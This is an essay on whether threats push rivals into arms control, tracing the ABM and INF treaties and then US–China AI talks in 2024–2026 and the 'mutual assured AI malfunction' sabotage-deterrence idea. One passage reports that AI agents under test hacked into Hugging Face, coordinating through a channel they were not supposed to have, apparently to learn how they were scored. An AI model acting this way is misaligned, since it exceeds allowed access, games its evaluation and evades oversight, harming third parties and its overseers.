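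Defense Secretary Laird soon regretted the offer. That summer some senators seemed willing to pay for more sites if the sites protected missile silos, and in 1971 American negotiators demanded four sites for every Soviet one, then two for one. The Pentagon then proposed placing interceptors beside every silo, thousands in all, while the Soviet Union kept its single site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger refused to pursue this because they had concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equality, and they settled for equal numbers in May 1972. The treaty might have failed if Nixon had sided with Laird.

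Soviet leaders probably worried more about what American electronics and computing might later produce than about two sites. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that they used the treaty to slow American technology where their own lagged. If so, the lagging state negotiated because it feared what the leader would do next, as the claim predicts. But the fear did not extend to other weapons. American officials had hoped that leaving their cities undefended would persuade the Soviet Union not to build large offensive missile forces. Trachtenberg points out that the greatest Soviet build-up of missiles designed to destroy American ones came after the treaty.

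### A bargaining chip that was kept

A bargaining chip is a weapon that a government develops at least partly to trade away. In 1973 Kissinger urged a reluctant Pentagon to keep paying for the long-range cruise missile, a small pilotless jet that flies low to avoid radar, partly because he wanted something to offer in the next round of talks. Within three years the armed services had found uses for it. When Kissinger tried to trade limits on it in early 1976, the Joint Chiefs and the defense secretary objected, and President Ford dropped the proposal. The United States began arming bombers with cruise missiles in the early 1980s, and the Soviet Union soon had its own.

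A few years earlier, MIRVs had also been built as a bargaining chip and then kept. Hayes argued in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race* that this method of negotiating fuels an arms race, and blamed it for the lack of progress at a Moscow summit. The criticism is fair where nobody has the authority or the will to give the chip up. The ground-launched cruise missile did end up in a trade, but only because NATO had made it part of a specific offer.

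### NATO's double decision, 1979 to 1987

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe but not the American mainland. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) collects much of the evidence on what followed. A former Soviet official recalled that a few men in charge of defence and the arms industry had decided to deploy it without expert advice, under heavy pressure from the missile factories. NATO had no equivalent missile. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, worried that if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, an American president might not risk American cities by answering with long-range weapons.

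On 12 December 1979 NATO's ministers decided to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe, and to offer talks on limiting such weapons in the meantime. *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers* (1979) also announced that NATO would withdraw 1,000 American nuclear warheads from Europe. The new missiles would arrive from 1983 unless the Soviet Union had stopped deploying the SS-20 by then, according to German History in Documents and Images' *NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (1979). The ministers had asked for talks without looking desperate, which Weisiger considers one of the main difficulties in opening negotiations.

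The Soviet Union at first refused to negotiate. Its spokesman, Leonid Zamyatin, said, "We are not prepared to hold talks on such a basis," according to Press (1979), a New Zealand newspaper. The refusal lasted about six months, until Brezhnev dropped it when Schmidt visited Moscow in the summer of 1980. Formal negotiations opened in Geneva in November 1981. That month President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all of its own.

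The talks produced nothing for two years. The Soviet Union wanted to count British and French nuclear weapons, and NATO would not. In July 1982 the two chief negotiators privately worked out a compromise that would have allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe and barred Pershing IIs, but both governments turned it down. Soviet leaders had reason to doubt that NATO would deploy its missiles, because millions of people in Western Europe were demonstrating against them. Meanwhile the Soviet Union kept adding SS-20s. In November 1983 the West German parliament approved deployment, the first Pershing IIs arrived, and the Soviet delegation walked out. The Soviet Union then moved shorter-range missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

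At the end of 1984, the threat seemed to have made things worse. But in January 1985 the American and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to resume talks, which now also covered long-range and space weapons. The negotiators met again on 12 March, the day after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he agreed to leave British and French forces out of the deal. In February 1987 he separated the issue of European missiles from the other subjects, and he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty on 8 December.

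By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692. These were only 3 or 4% of the two countries' nuclear arsenals, and the treaty let both keep the warheads. It also did not cover missiles launched from ships and aircraft, so the rest of the American cruise missile programme survived.

### Pressure or Gorbachev

The Pershing II gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to want this treaty. It could reach Soviet territory in perhaps 15 to 20 minutes by NATO's estimate, or 5 to 8 by the Soviet one, and the Soviet Union had no defence against it. Gorbachev wrote that by signing the treaty "we had literally removed a pistol held to our head". Kieninger reports that George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, thought a build-up had to come before the treaty, because the Soviet Union would not otherwise reduce its SS-20s. In 1985 the Soviet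 Union agreed to resume talks while Gorbachev's predecessor was still in office, which also supports the view that the build-up helped bring it to negotiate.

Those who credit Gorbachev can point out that the same missiles had been in place since 1983 without producing a treaty under the two leaders before him. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that "Reagan's belligerence backfired" and hardened the Soviet position. Gorbachev thought the arms race was dangerous and was ruining the Soviet economy. He also made concessions without being offered anything in exchange. In August 1985 he stopped nuclear tests for a year and a half, although the United States went on testing, and in 1988 he announced a cut of half a million troops. He might well have reduced the SS-20 force without the Pershing IIs, though perhaps not to zero.

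The American missile defence programme of the 1980s, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), does not fit well with the view that more pressure brought more concessions. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev refused to sign anything on European missiles unless Reagan limited SDI, and Reagan would not. According to Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton's chapter in Gassert and colleagues' book, Soviet scientists then helped persuade Gorbachev that SDI would not work. Because he had become less afraid of it, he dropped the condition a few months later, and an agreement became possible.

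A much smaller threat worked quickly. In April 1987 Shultz told Gorbachev that if the treaty did not cover a new Soviet missile, the SS-23, the United States would have to put similar missiles in Europe. Gorbachev agreed to include it, and he and his foreign minister kept the chief of the general staff out of the room when they made the decision. The Soviet defence minister called the decision a "state crime". Soviet negotiators had presented the SS-23 as having a range of 400 kilometres, below the treaty's threshold of 500, but an internal paper that October put its maximum range at up to 600.

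Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, credits the treaty mostly to trust between Reagan and Gorbachev, and argues that earlier build-ups had fed the distrust that blocked disarmament. Trust probably made the final concessions easier, but it does not explain why the two men had something so specific to exchange. Gassert and colleagues also note that trust would not have grown unless both men had an interest in it.

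The evidence best supports an explanation that combines NATO's missiles, Gorbachev's aims and the Soviet economy. NATO's missiles gave the Soviet Union a reason to want these weapons eliminated on both sides, and gave the United States something to trade. Gorbachev's aims explain why the deal came when it did, and why he agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the other side. The economy mattered less directly, because scrapping these missiles saved little money and some were expensive to destroy. But the economy did give Gorbachev a reason to end the whole confrontation, and this treaty was a first step.

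The case also doesn't fit the report's labels well. NATO was behind the Soviet Union in this class of weapon when it made the threat, and the Soviet Union gave up more.

### Advantage, upheaval and opposed aims

Maurer explains why both sides may sign even when each is trying to get ahead. A leader in political trouble may accept poor terms to win a success at home, as some observers think Gorbachev did. Two states may also value different things, or each may expect the future to favour it. Laird and other American supporters of missile defence accepted the ABM Treaty as a way to hold back the Soviet Union until American technology improved and Congress was willing to pay. They made sure that the treaty allowed research and included a right to withdraw. The United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001, when the technology seemed ready and Russia had refused to amend the treaty.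 A state that gives in to a threat may therefore only delay the weapon, although in this case the delay lasted about thirty years.

*Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when domestic political upheaval in one state makes its rivals less sure how it will behave. Rivals won't sign an agreement if they are certain the other side will cheat, but once they think it might comply, an agreement becomes worth the risk if it includes close monitoring.

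Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a deal with an honest rival is worth 4, a deal with a cheat is worth −6, and having no deal is worth 0. Inspection subtracts 1 from the value of a deal but reduces the loss from cheating from 6 to 1.

| Chance that the rival is honest | Value of a deal without inspection | Value of a deal with inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −5 | −1.5 |
| 50% | −1 | 0.5 |
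| 90% | 3 | 2.5 |

At 10% no deal is worth signing, at 50% only a deal with inspections is, and at 90% the drawbacks of inspection outweigh its benefits. Vaynman adds that friendly states may also turn to formal agreements when they become less sure of each other, but with light monitoring such as data exchanges.

The INF Treaty fits this account well. American officials were still arguing in September 1987 about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and the treaty they signed had unusually intrusive inspections. Gorbachev's advisers had noted Reagan's troubles after the Iran–Contra scandal, in which his staff secretly sold arms to Iran, though Vaynman acknowledges that there are few precise accounts of what Soviet leaders concluded from this. If the argument is right, a threat alone makes having no deal worse for the rival but gives it no reason to think that the threatening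 state will keep its word.

Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, doubts that this approach can work with China or Russia today. He argues that both countries want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to preserve, and that they will not bargain away their arsenals because the weapons serve that aim. He quotes the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control works best when states need it least. CSBA, a defence research group in Washington, also sees few reasons for either country to negotiate, but it proposes a new dual-track strategy combining military steps with arms control offers.

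Trachtenberg is right that a treaty cannot settle a contest over who leads the world. But the United States and the Soviet Union, despite their opposed aims throughout the Cold War, shared an interest in getting rid of missiles that left them minutes to decide how to respond. Trachtenberg cites Russia's later violation of the INF Treaty as evidence that such agreements fail, but the treaty had kept these missiles out of Europe for more than two decades before the United States first publicly accused Russia of violating it in 2014.

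### When a threat helps

These cases come almost entirely from one rivalry, and we cannot know what would have happened in the 1980s without the Pershing II. But they suggest that the rival's ability to respond matters a great deal. The Soviet Union copied the hydrogen bomb, MIRVs and the cruise missile. It could not respond to the Pershing II in the same way because it had no comparable bases near the United States, and the missiles it moved into East Germany did nothing to protect Moscow.

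It also mattered whether the state making the threat could stop building. Nixon overruled the Pentagon to limit missile defence. Reagan went ahead with the zero option despite the doubts of Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, whose officials had wanted the new missiles for their own sake. Nobody overruled the supporters of MIRVs or the cruise missile, and the United States kept both.

An American threat to build more powerful AI would be easy to believe because American companies are already building it, but this also makes a promise to stop hard to believe. In the earlier example, if *p* and *q* are both 0.95, the threat gives the rival no reason to agree, however much it fears the result. The United States would need the legal power to hold its companies back and would have to show it was prepared to use it. Measures that a government can start and stop by order, such as export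 controls on chips, are closer to what Truman did in 1945.

China could also match an American buildup, at least partly, since it has stayed within months of the American frontier with far fewer chips. NATO's threat took eight years to produce a treaty, and both sides added missiles in the meantime. The SS-20 changed little between 1979 and 1987, so the negotiators could still trade it. After eight years of racing in AI, the two governments would be bargaining over very different systems from the ones that had worried them at the start.

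## The American and Chinese talks on AI, and pressure through chips and trade

Since May 2024 the United States and China have agreed that humans should decide on any use of nuclear weapons. They have also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. None of this limits AI development in either country, and they have not agreed on a way to check what the other does. The talks still help test the claim that the country that is behind negotiates only out of fear, because China has trailed in frontier models throughout this period while the United States has restricted China's supply of chips.

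### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The American and Chinese governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, says the Americans sent technical experts to discuss the gravest dangers, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about controls on AI chips. Singer (2026) gives a similar account of the meeting in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* and considers it a failure. Chinese researchers, however, call the exchange professional and constructive in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

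China's complaint was predictable. In October 2022 the United States had barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. So when the Geneva talks began, China was already under a limit on compute that it had never accepted and that did not apply to the United States.

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States gave up very little by agreeing, since it had announced the same rule for its own forces in 2022. McGuire thinks the statement was sensible but a poor model for harder agreements, because he sees no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up. According to the Fudan researchers, a second round of the AI talks never made it onto the agenda after President Trump returned to office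 in January 2025.

### Beijing, May 2026

When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, wanted a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. China's foreign ministry announced the dialogue without giving an agenda. Before the summit, the Chinese ambassador in Washington had urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off". The newsletter aisafetychina took this remark as a sign that Beijing might discuss a wider range of dangers (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

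Both governments have reason to share Bessent's aim, because neither wants terrorists to have a powerful hacking tool. But a rule restricting who can obtain powerful models would force Chinese developers to change how they release their work, while American developers would change little, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan, warned during the summit against using AI security as a reason to treat open-source models and other civilian work as threats. Chinese negotiators could reasonably see the American proposal as limiting only their side.

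The United States also relaxed its chip controls slightly that week. The Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. The Fudan researchers put the limit at 75,000 chips per buyer, or as many as 750,000 in total. An H200 does about as much computing as an H100, so full orders would have provided roughly nine times the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia.

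Nvidia had delivered none of them by late May. Trump said China had chosen not to approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. The Fudan researchers blame the American terms. Washington wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese officials worry about tampering and backdoors. Both explanations may be true. Either way, China passed up a very large amount of compute rather than accept it on American terms.

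Neither government presented the chips as part of a bargain over AI safety. The American trade representative said chip controls had not been a major topic. Trump first said the subject had not come up, then said it had.

### Washington, September 2026

Bessent expected the new talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months. He and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI in New York in September during a round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, as the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported. The American side proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", in words quoted by Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around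 AI and Stability?*

The presidents endorsed the dialogue and the incident channel at the White House on 25 September. They also extended their trade truce by two months and agreed to improve communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments could not agree on a name for the dialogue, so the American statement announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one an AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which also differ on timing. The American statement promised another exchange by November, and the Chinese one in November.

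China had argued for broad international rules on AI, including ethical standards, and had recently set up an international organisation for AI cooperation. On 28 September, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the narrower arrangement with Washington meant that China had adopted the American approach. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik. He did not say that China had changed its position.

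Trump would not go further than the dialogue and the channel. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is good evidence for the first half of the claim, because the president of the leading state gave its lead as his reason for refusing limits.

### The companies' call to slow down

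Less than two weeks before the Washington summit, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of frontier AI. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) describes their statements as new commitments. The call fits Gan's finding that a company may welcome a limit that also binds its rivals, though it was surprising because these companies had the most to gain from speed.

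Chinese competitors could keep racing if American companies slowed down, which may explain why Anthropic has asked for tighter chip controls as well as a slower pace. On 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing, it published a report arguing that loopholes in the controls could let Chinese laboratories come within a few months of American ones. If the controls widened the gap, American companies could slow down for longer before anyone overtook them. A Chinese official would see the same policy as an attempt to hold China back while American companies slowed down.

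Neither government took up the slowdown. At the September summit, Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Xi called for AI to remain under human control, which does not commit China to any particular pace of development.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

The presidents met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The news aggregator BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the two leaders had agreed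 on "minimum guardrails", and that Washington had tightened its controls on advanced AI chips just before the meeting.

The next day, Bessent announced a more specific result, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but "involved" could describe both an officer who approves every strike and one who approved a list of targets a week earlier and then let the machines choose among them. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. An outside observer would also struggle to tell whether a human had made a given decision.

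It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange that both governments had promised for November. Two days before the presidents met, the exchange was still due, and the governments had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and the presidents did discuss AI there. They may have treated their own conversation as the promised exchange.

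Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and so make an accidental conflict less likely. She does not count them as arms control, because they do not restrain either country's AI or alter the balance between the two, and they include no enforcement or verification. The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1963 had the same purpose and was worth having, but both countries kept building missiles.

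### Whether China talks because it is behind

In May, Bessent told CNBC that keeping the American lead in AI was "of utmost importance" and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of it. He added that he did not think there would be any discussions if China were ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

China's lag behind the United States cannot explain why the two sides talked in some years and not in others. China was behind in 2024, when it went to Geneva, and in 2025, when there was no dialogue. McGuire, who is unsympathetic to the Chinese position, says that Beijing had long wanted one. The dialogue lapsed when the American government changed, and resumed when the new government became interested.

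Being behind helps explain why China's diplomats asked for relief from chip controls in Geneva. A country with enough chips of its own would not have needed it. McGuire concludes that Beijing uses safety talks to get the technology it needs to catch up. If he is right, China joined the talks because it hoped to get chips, and American pressure gave it a grievance but did not make it more willing to accept limits.

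Chinese officials give other reasons. Guo said in September that the dialogue would help AI benefit everyone and was part of building a relationship with the United States based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to the state news agency Xinhua. The wish for equal treatment seems sincere, because China gains standing whenever Washington treats it as the other AI power. The Fudan researchers read Bessent's remarks in May as the first public American admission that China was a peer, although Bessent had meant to show that the United States was ahead.

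Chinese scholars write more about the dangers. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued before the Beijing summit that the most pressing risks cross borders, and that one country could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack. She thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and proposed narrow cooperation, such as testing models and reporting incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to turn the nuclear statement into detailed rules, but he also thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic. Cai saw a security dilemma in the AI race, and insisted that China would not be "folded passively" into safety rules that the United States had written alone.

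These scholars are close to the Chinese policy world, but they do not decide policy, and what they publish during a summit is partly meant for American readers. Singer notes that the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to his company's. Such tests are better evidence of concern than speeches because they take years of work. They suggest that at least some Chinese institutions worry about these risks for their own sake, though a country can run such tests and still refuse every limit.

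Chinese strategists also appear to distrust limits as such. According to McGuire, leading military thinkers in China describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Someone who believed this would suspect a trick in any limit the leading country proposed, and more American pressure could confirm the suspicion.

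Agreeing to talk commits a government to little, so the talks are not a hard test of any of these explanations. As far as the public record shows, neither government has offered the other a limit that would bind them both. Xi's calls for coordination resemble the Soviet proposals of 1946 in one respect, since a country that is behind loses little by recommending restraint to a leading country that has already refused it.

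### McGuire's case for maximum pressure

McGuire thinks that China will not accept a meaningful limit while it believes it can catch up and does not fear American reprisals for cheating. He sees three ways to change this. The United States could let China catch up and hope that it behaves well, wait for a disaster that frightens Beijing, or close every loophole in its chip controls and widen its lead. He favors the third. He estimates that tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four months, because China will make only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms. He expects that China would then see American AI as a serious threat and welcome even modest constraints on it, and that China would comply with the agreement because it would expect the United States to catch it cheating.

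The first step of this argument is plausible, since Chinese developers depend heavily on compute rented abroad. But McGuire does not show how tighter controls would produce a lead of eighteen months or more, and Chinese laboratories have so far kept up better than their chip supply would suggest.

The harder problem comes after the pressure has worked. In an invented example, a deal would fix the American lead at eight months, and both governments agree on what the lead would become without a deal.

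| Lead without a deal | Effect of the deal on China | Effect of the deal on the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | Falls 8 months further behind | Gains 8 months |
| 8 months | None | None |
| 24 months | Recovers 16 months | Gives up 16 months |

If the two governments cared only about the lead, they would not reach an agreement in any row, because each would gain exactly what the other lost. Pressure that moved them from the second row to the third would make China want the deal and give the United States a reason to refuse it. Both could sign only if they also feared a common danger, or disagreed about how the race would go. A twenty-four-month lead might even make the danger seem smaller to officials in Washington, who could tell themselves they had time to be careful.

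McGuire would also keep chip controls out of the negotiations. He wants the United States to tighten them whether or not China agrees to anything, so China could not escape them by agreeing, as it could with the kind of threat Schelling describes. The controls might still weaken China enough to change its mind, but the United States would then have to bargain over limits on its own AI, which Trump has refused to accept because he wants to protect the American lead.

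McGuire's own account of the Cold War also gives reason to doubt that pressure leads to agreement. He writes that American and Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing substantial until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that the hotline agreement and the partial test ban followed within a year. This slightly understates the earlier record, since both countries had stopped testing from 1958 to 1961. But the United States had far more warheads throughout the years before the crisis, and this lead had not produced a treaty. McGuire credits the fright that both countries shared in 1962, and argues that China has no such memory. The Soviet Union accepted limits on its long-range missiles only in 1972, after it had largely caught up.

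### Threatening to throttle China

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign an agreement on the pace of AI that would put it in second place for good, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The most obvious ways to throttle China's AI are to cut off its chips and to restrict other trade.

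The restrictions are a better threat than McGuire's if the United States would lift them in exchange for slower AI development on both sides, because China could then end the punishment by agreeing. NATO made the same kind of offer when it proposed to cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union gave up its own, which led to the INF Treaty. The promise to lift the restrictions is also easier to believe because a president can lift export controls by order.

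The premise that states resist accepting second place has good historical support. The Soviet Union insisted on equality in the ABM Treaty, and Japan came to resent being allowed fewer battleships than Britain and the United States. China would probably also resent an AI agreement that froze the American lead, and it would have to trust the Americans not to use that lead against it. But the United States would have the least reason to sign an agreement that let China catch up.

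China can also respond to trade pressure by restricting its own exports. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons, and supplies to the United States fell. Under the truce that followed, Washington suspended a new rule that would have extended its export controls to many more Chinese-owned companies. In September 2026, American officials were still trying to restore rare earth shipments to what the White House called "appropriate levels".

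This experience is a stronger argument against a general trade threat than against a narrow one. China cannot yet make enough advanced chips to replace those it gets from American companies, so cutting off chips would hurt China more than the United States. But China could respond by restricting rare earth exports. Washington would have to decide in advance how much economic damage it would accept to slow AI development, and a government that has refused to slow down at all is unlikely to accept much.

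### The case for selling China more chips

Hardly anyone in Washington proposes trading chips directly for safety promises. Singer wants the United States to reject "chips for safety" in 2026 as it did in 2024, and McGuire calls loosening export controls a gamble on Chinese goodwill. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said after the Beijing summit that it would be "dumb" to sell the best technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead.

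There is still a serious argument for selling China more chips, which is that a country that relies on American chips has something to lose if the sales stop. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Controls also guarantee customers to Chinese chip makers, which helps fund replacements for American chips, so on this view each year of controls reduces American leverage. According to the Fudan researchers, Chinese companies supplied more than 41% of the AI accelerator chips shipped in their home market in 2025, and China's share of Nvidia's revenue had fallen from over 20% to around 5%.

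China has shown little interest in depending on American chips, which weakens the argument. In 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, after the United States had allowed sales to resume. A year later the H200s went undelivered. Chinese leaders seem to understand that Lutnick's plan would make them dependent, and to prefer building their own industry, even if more slowly. Washington also cannot take back chips already delivered if China breaks a promise.

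Renting compute would avoid that problem. If Chinese companies trained models on American-controlled machines in other countries, the United States could reward cooperation with access and end it within hours. This would give China a continuing reason to keep an agreement. But the access would also help China's AI while it lasted, and a Chinese company could copy a finished model to China before anyone cut the connection. Beijing would also have doubts about training its most important systems on computers that a rival could watch or switch off.

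### Fear of the technology itself

Both governments may be talking because AI has begun to frighten them. If so, the important event was the appearance of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious weaknesses in widely used software in the spring of 2026. Banks and other companies had to make urgent repairs. Bessent, whose concerns included the banks, said before the Beijing summit that the previous month had brought "a step change in the power of one large language model".

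A second shock came in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026) found that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. They had coordinated through a message board that they were not supposed to have. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring them.

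| 2026 | Signs of danger | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| January and February | | Chinese scholars and a former vice foreign minister call for cooperation at Davos and Munich |
| April and May | Mythos exposes flaws in widely used software | Trump and Xi agree to start a dialogue |
| July and August | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, and METR publishes its findings | The dialogue has not yet begun |
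| September | Heads of AI companies call for a slowdown | First talks in New York, then agreement on an incident channel |

The timing suggests that Mythos was a reason for the American change of mind. The Trump administration had left the dialogue dormant for more than a year, then revived it within weeks of the model's appearance, and Bessent talked mainly about hackers and banks. Mythos explains China's interest less well, because that interest was older. Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had called in January for official talks to resume. But Mythos did give the Chinese a new argument. In May, an essay by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy institutes, used the model as an example of why the two countries should manage AI's dangers together.

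OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months after the May agreement, so they cannot have caused it, but they could have influenced what the two governments did in September. In New York the Americans proposed warnings about serious incidents, and by then there was a recent example of an incident that a foreign government might have mistaken for an attack. In May Bessent had emphasised criminals and terrorists, who would have to obtain a model before misusing it. An incident channel also covers a model that misbehaves while its owner is running it. The timing suggests a connection, but Chinese scholars had already proposed such a channel in May, and no official has publicly said that the Hugging Face attack was the reason for the American proposal.

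So far, fear has produced warnings and talks, the least demanding steps the two governments could have agreed on. Fear can also speed up the race. McGuire describes current models as the most powerful hacking weapons ever made and concludes that the United States must get further ahead of China. The Chinese institute responded to the same kind of model by calling for joint governance. A government has a reason to slow down if it fears its own AI, but a reason to speed up if it mostly fears its rival's. Bessent's dialogue reflects both fears, since it provides for warnings about accidents but, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), contains no commitment to slow down.

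## Threatening to disable a rival's AI project

China has too few chips to threaten credibly that it will outbuild the United States in AI, a threat better suited to a country with money and factories to spare. But it could threaten to wreck American data centres. A country that is behind can make this kind of threat to keep the leader from pulling away, without matching the leader's spending. Carrying out the threat would be a preventive attack, which is the use of force or sabotage to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have.

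A state that is behind in AI would be demanding that the leader not finish something. Schelling thought such a demand easier to enforce than a demand to undo something, such as NATO's demand that the Soviet Union give up its SS-20 missiles. The two kinds of demand differ less here, because American companies are already working towards the systems China might want to prevent and would have to stop.

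### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known version of this idea is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state that built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might keep control of it and dominate everyone else, or lose control and endanger everyone. Either outcome threatens its rivals' survival, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished.

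The clearest trigger would be an intelligence recursion, Hendrycks and colleagues' term for AI systems doing AI research without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works a hundred times as fast as a person. Even if the copies together made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. Rivals would start with mild measures and escalate if these failed.

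| Step | What the rival would do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages and break into their phones and offices |
| Covert sabotage | Steal models, spoil training runs, make chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disable data centres or their power plants, delete code |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres at once, or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

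Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want governments to build large data centres far from cities, and they want an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres, just as the ABM Treaty left both sides open to nuclear retaliation.

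Some proponents of threatening sabotage expect it to lead to negotiation, because a state that fears sabotage has a reason to show that its data centres are doing harmless work. It might then accept inspections that it would otherwise refuse. They think a voluntary pause would fail because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and could do nothing about it. A state able to sabotage its rival's project could punish a violation without waiting for a court or the Security Council.

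They also claim that this standoff already exists. *Refining MAIM* (2025), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as one researcher's view, asks why, then, we do not already see threats or sabotage, apart from export controls. Governments would hide sabotage if they could, so its absence from the news proves little. But a threat has to reach the other government to deter it, and American companies announce plans to automate their research as if they did not expect an attack.

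### Whether a rival could spot the project and stop it

A follower has to notice that the leader is automating its research while there is still time to act. In its essay, MIRI doubts that a follower could. AI speeds up researchers' work gradually, so a developer could reach full automation in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. A model trained to write software also gets better at AI research, whether or not anyone intended it to, and developers often improve a model a good deal after training. Developers themselves have trouble predicting these abilities, and a foreign spy would know less.

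The time available is also in dispute. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, discusses David Abecassis's objection that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. They also deny that a threat needs a precise line. Their example is that American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. This example helps them less than they suppose, because a vague line is more useful when crossing it is obvious. Everyone would notice a national blackout, but a company can automate its research without anybody outside knowing.

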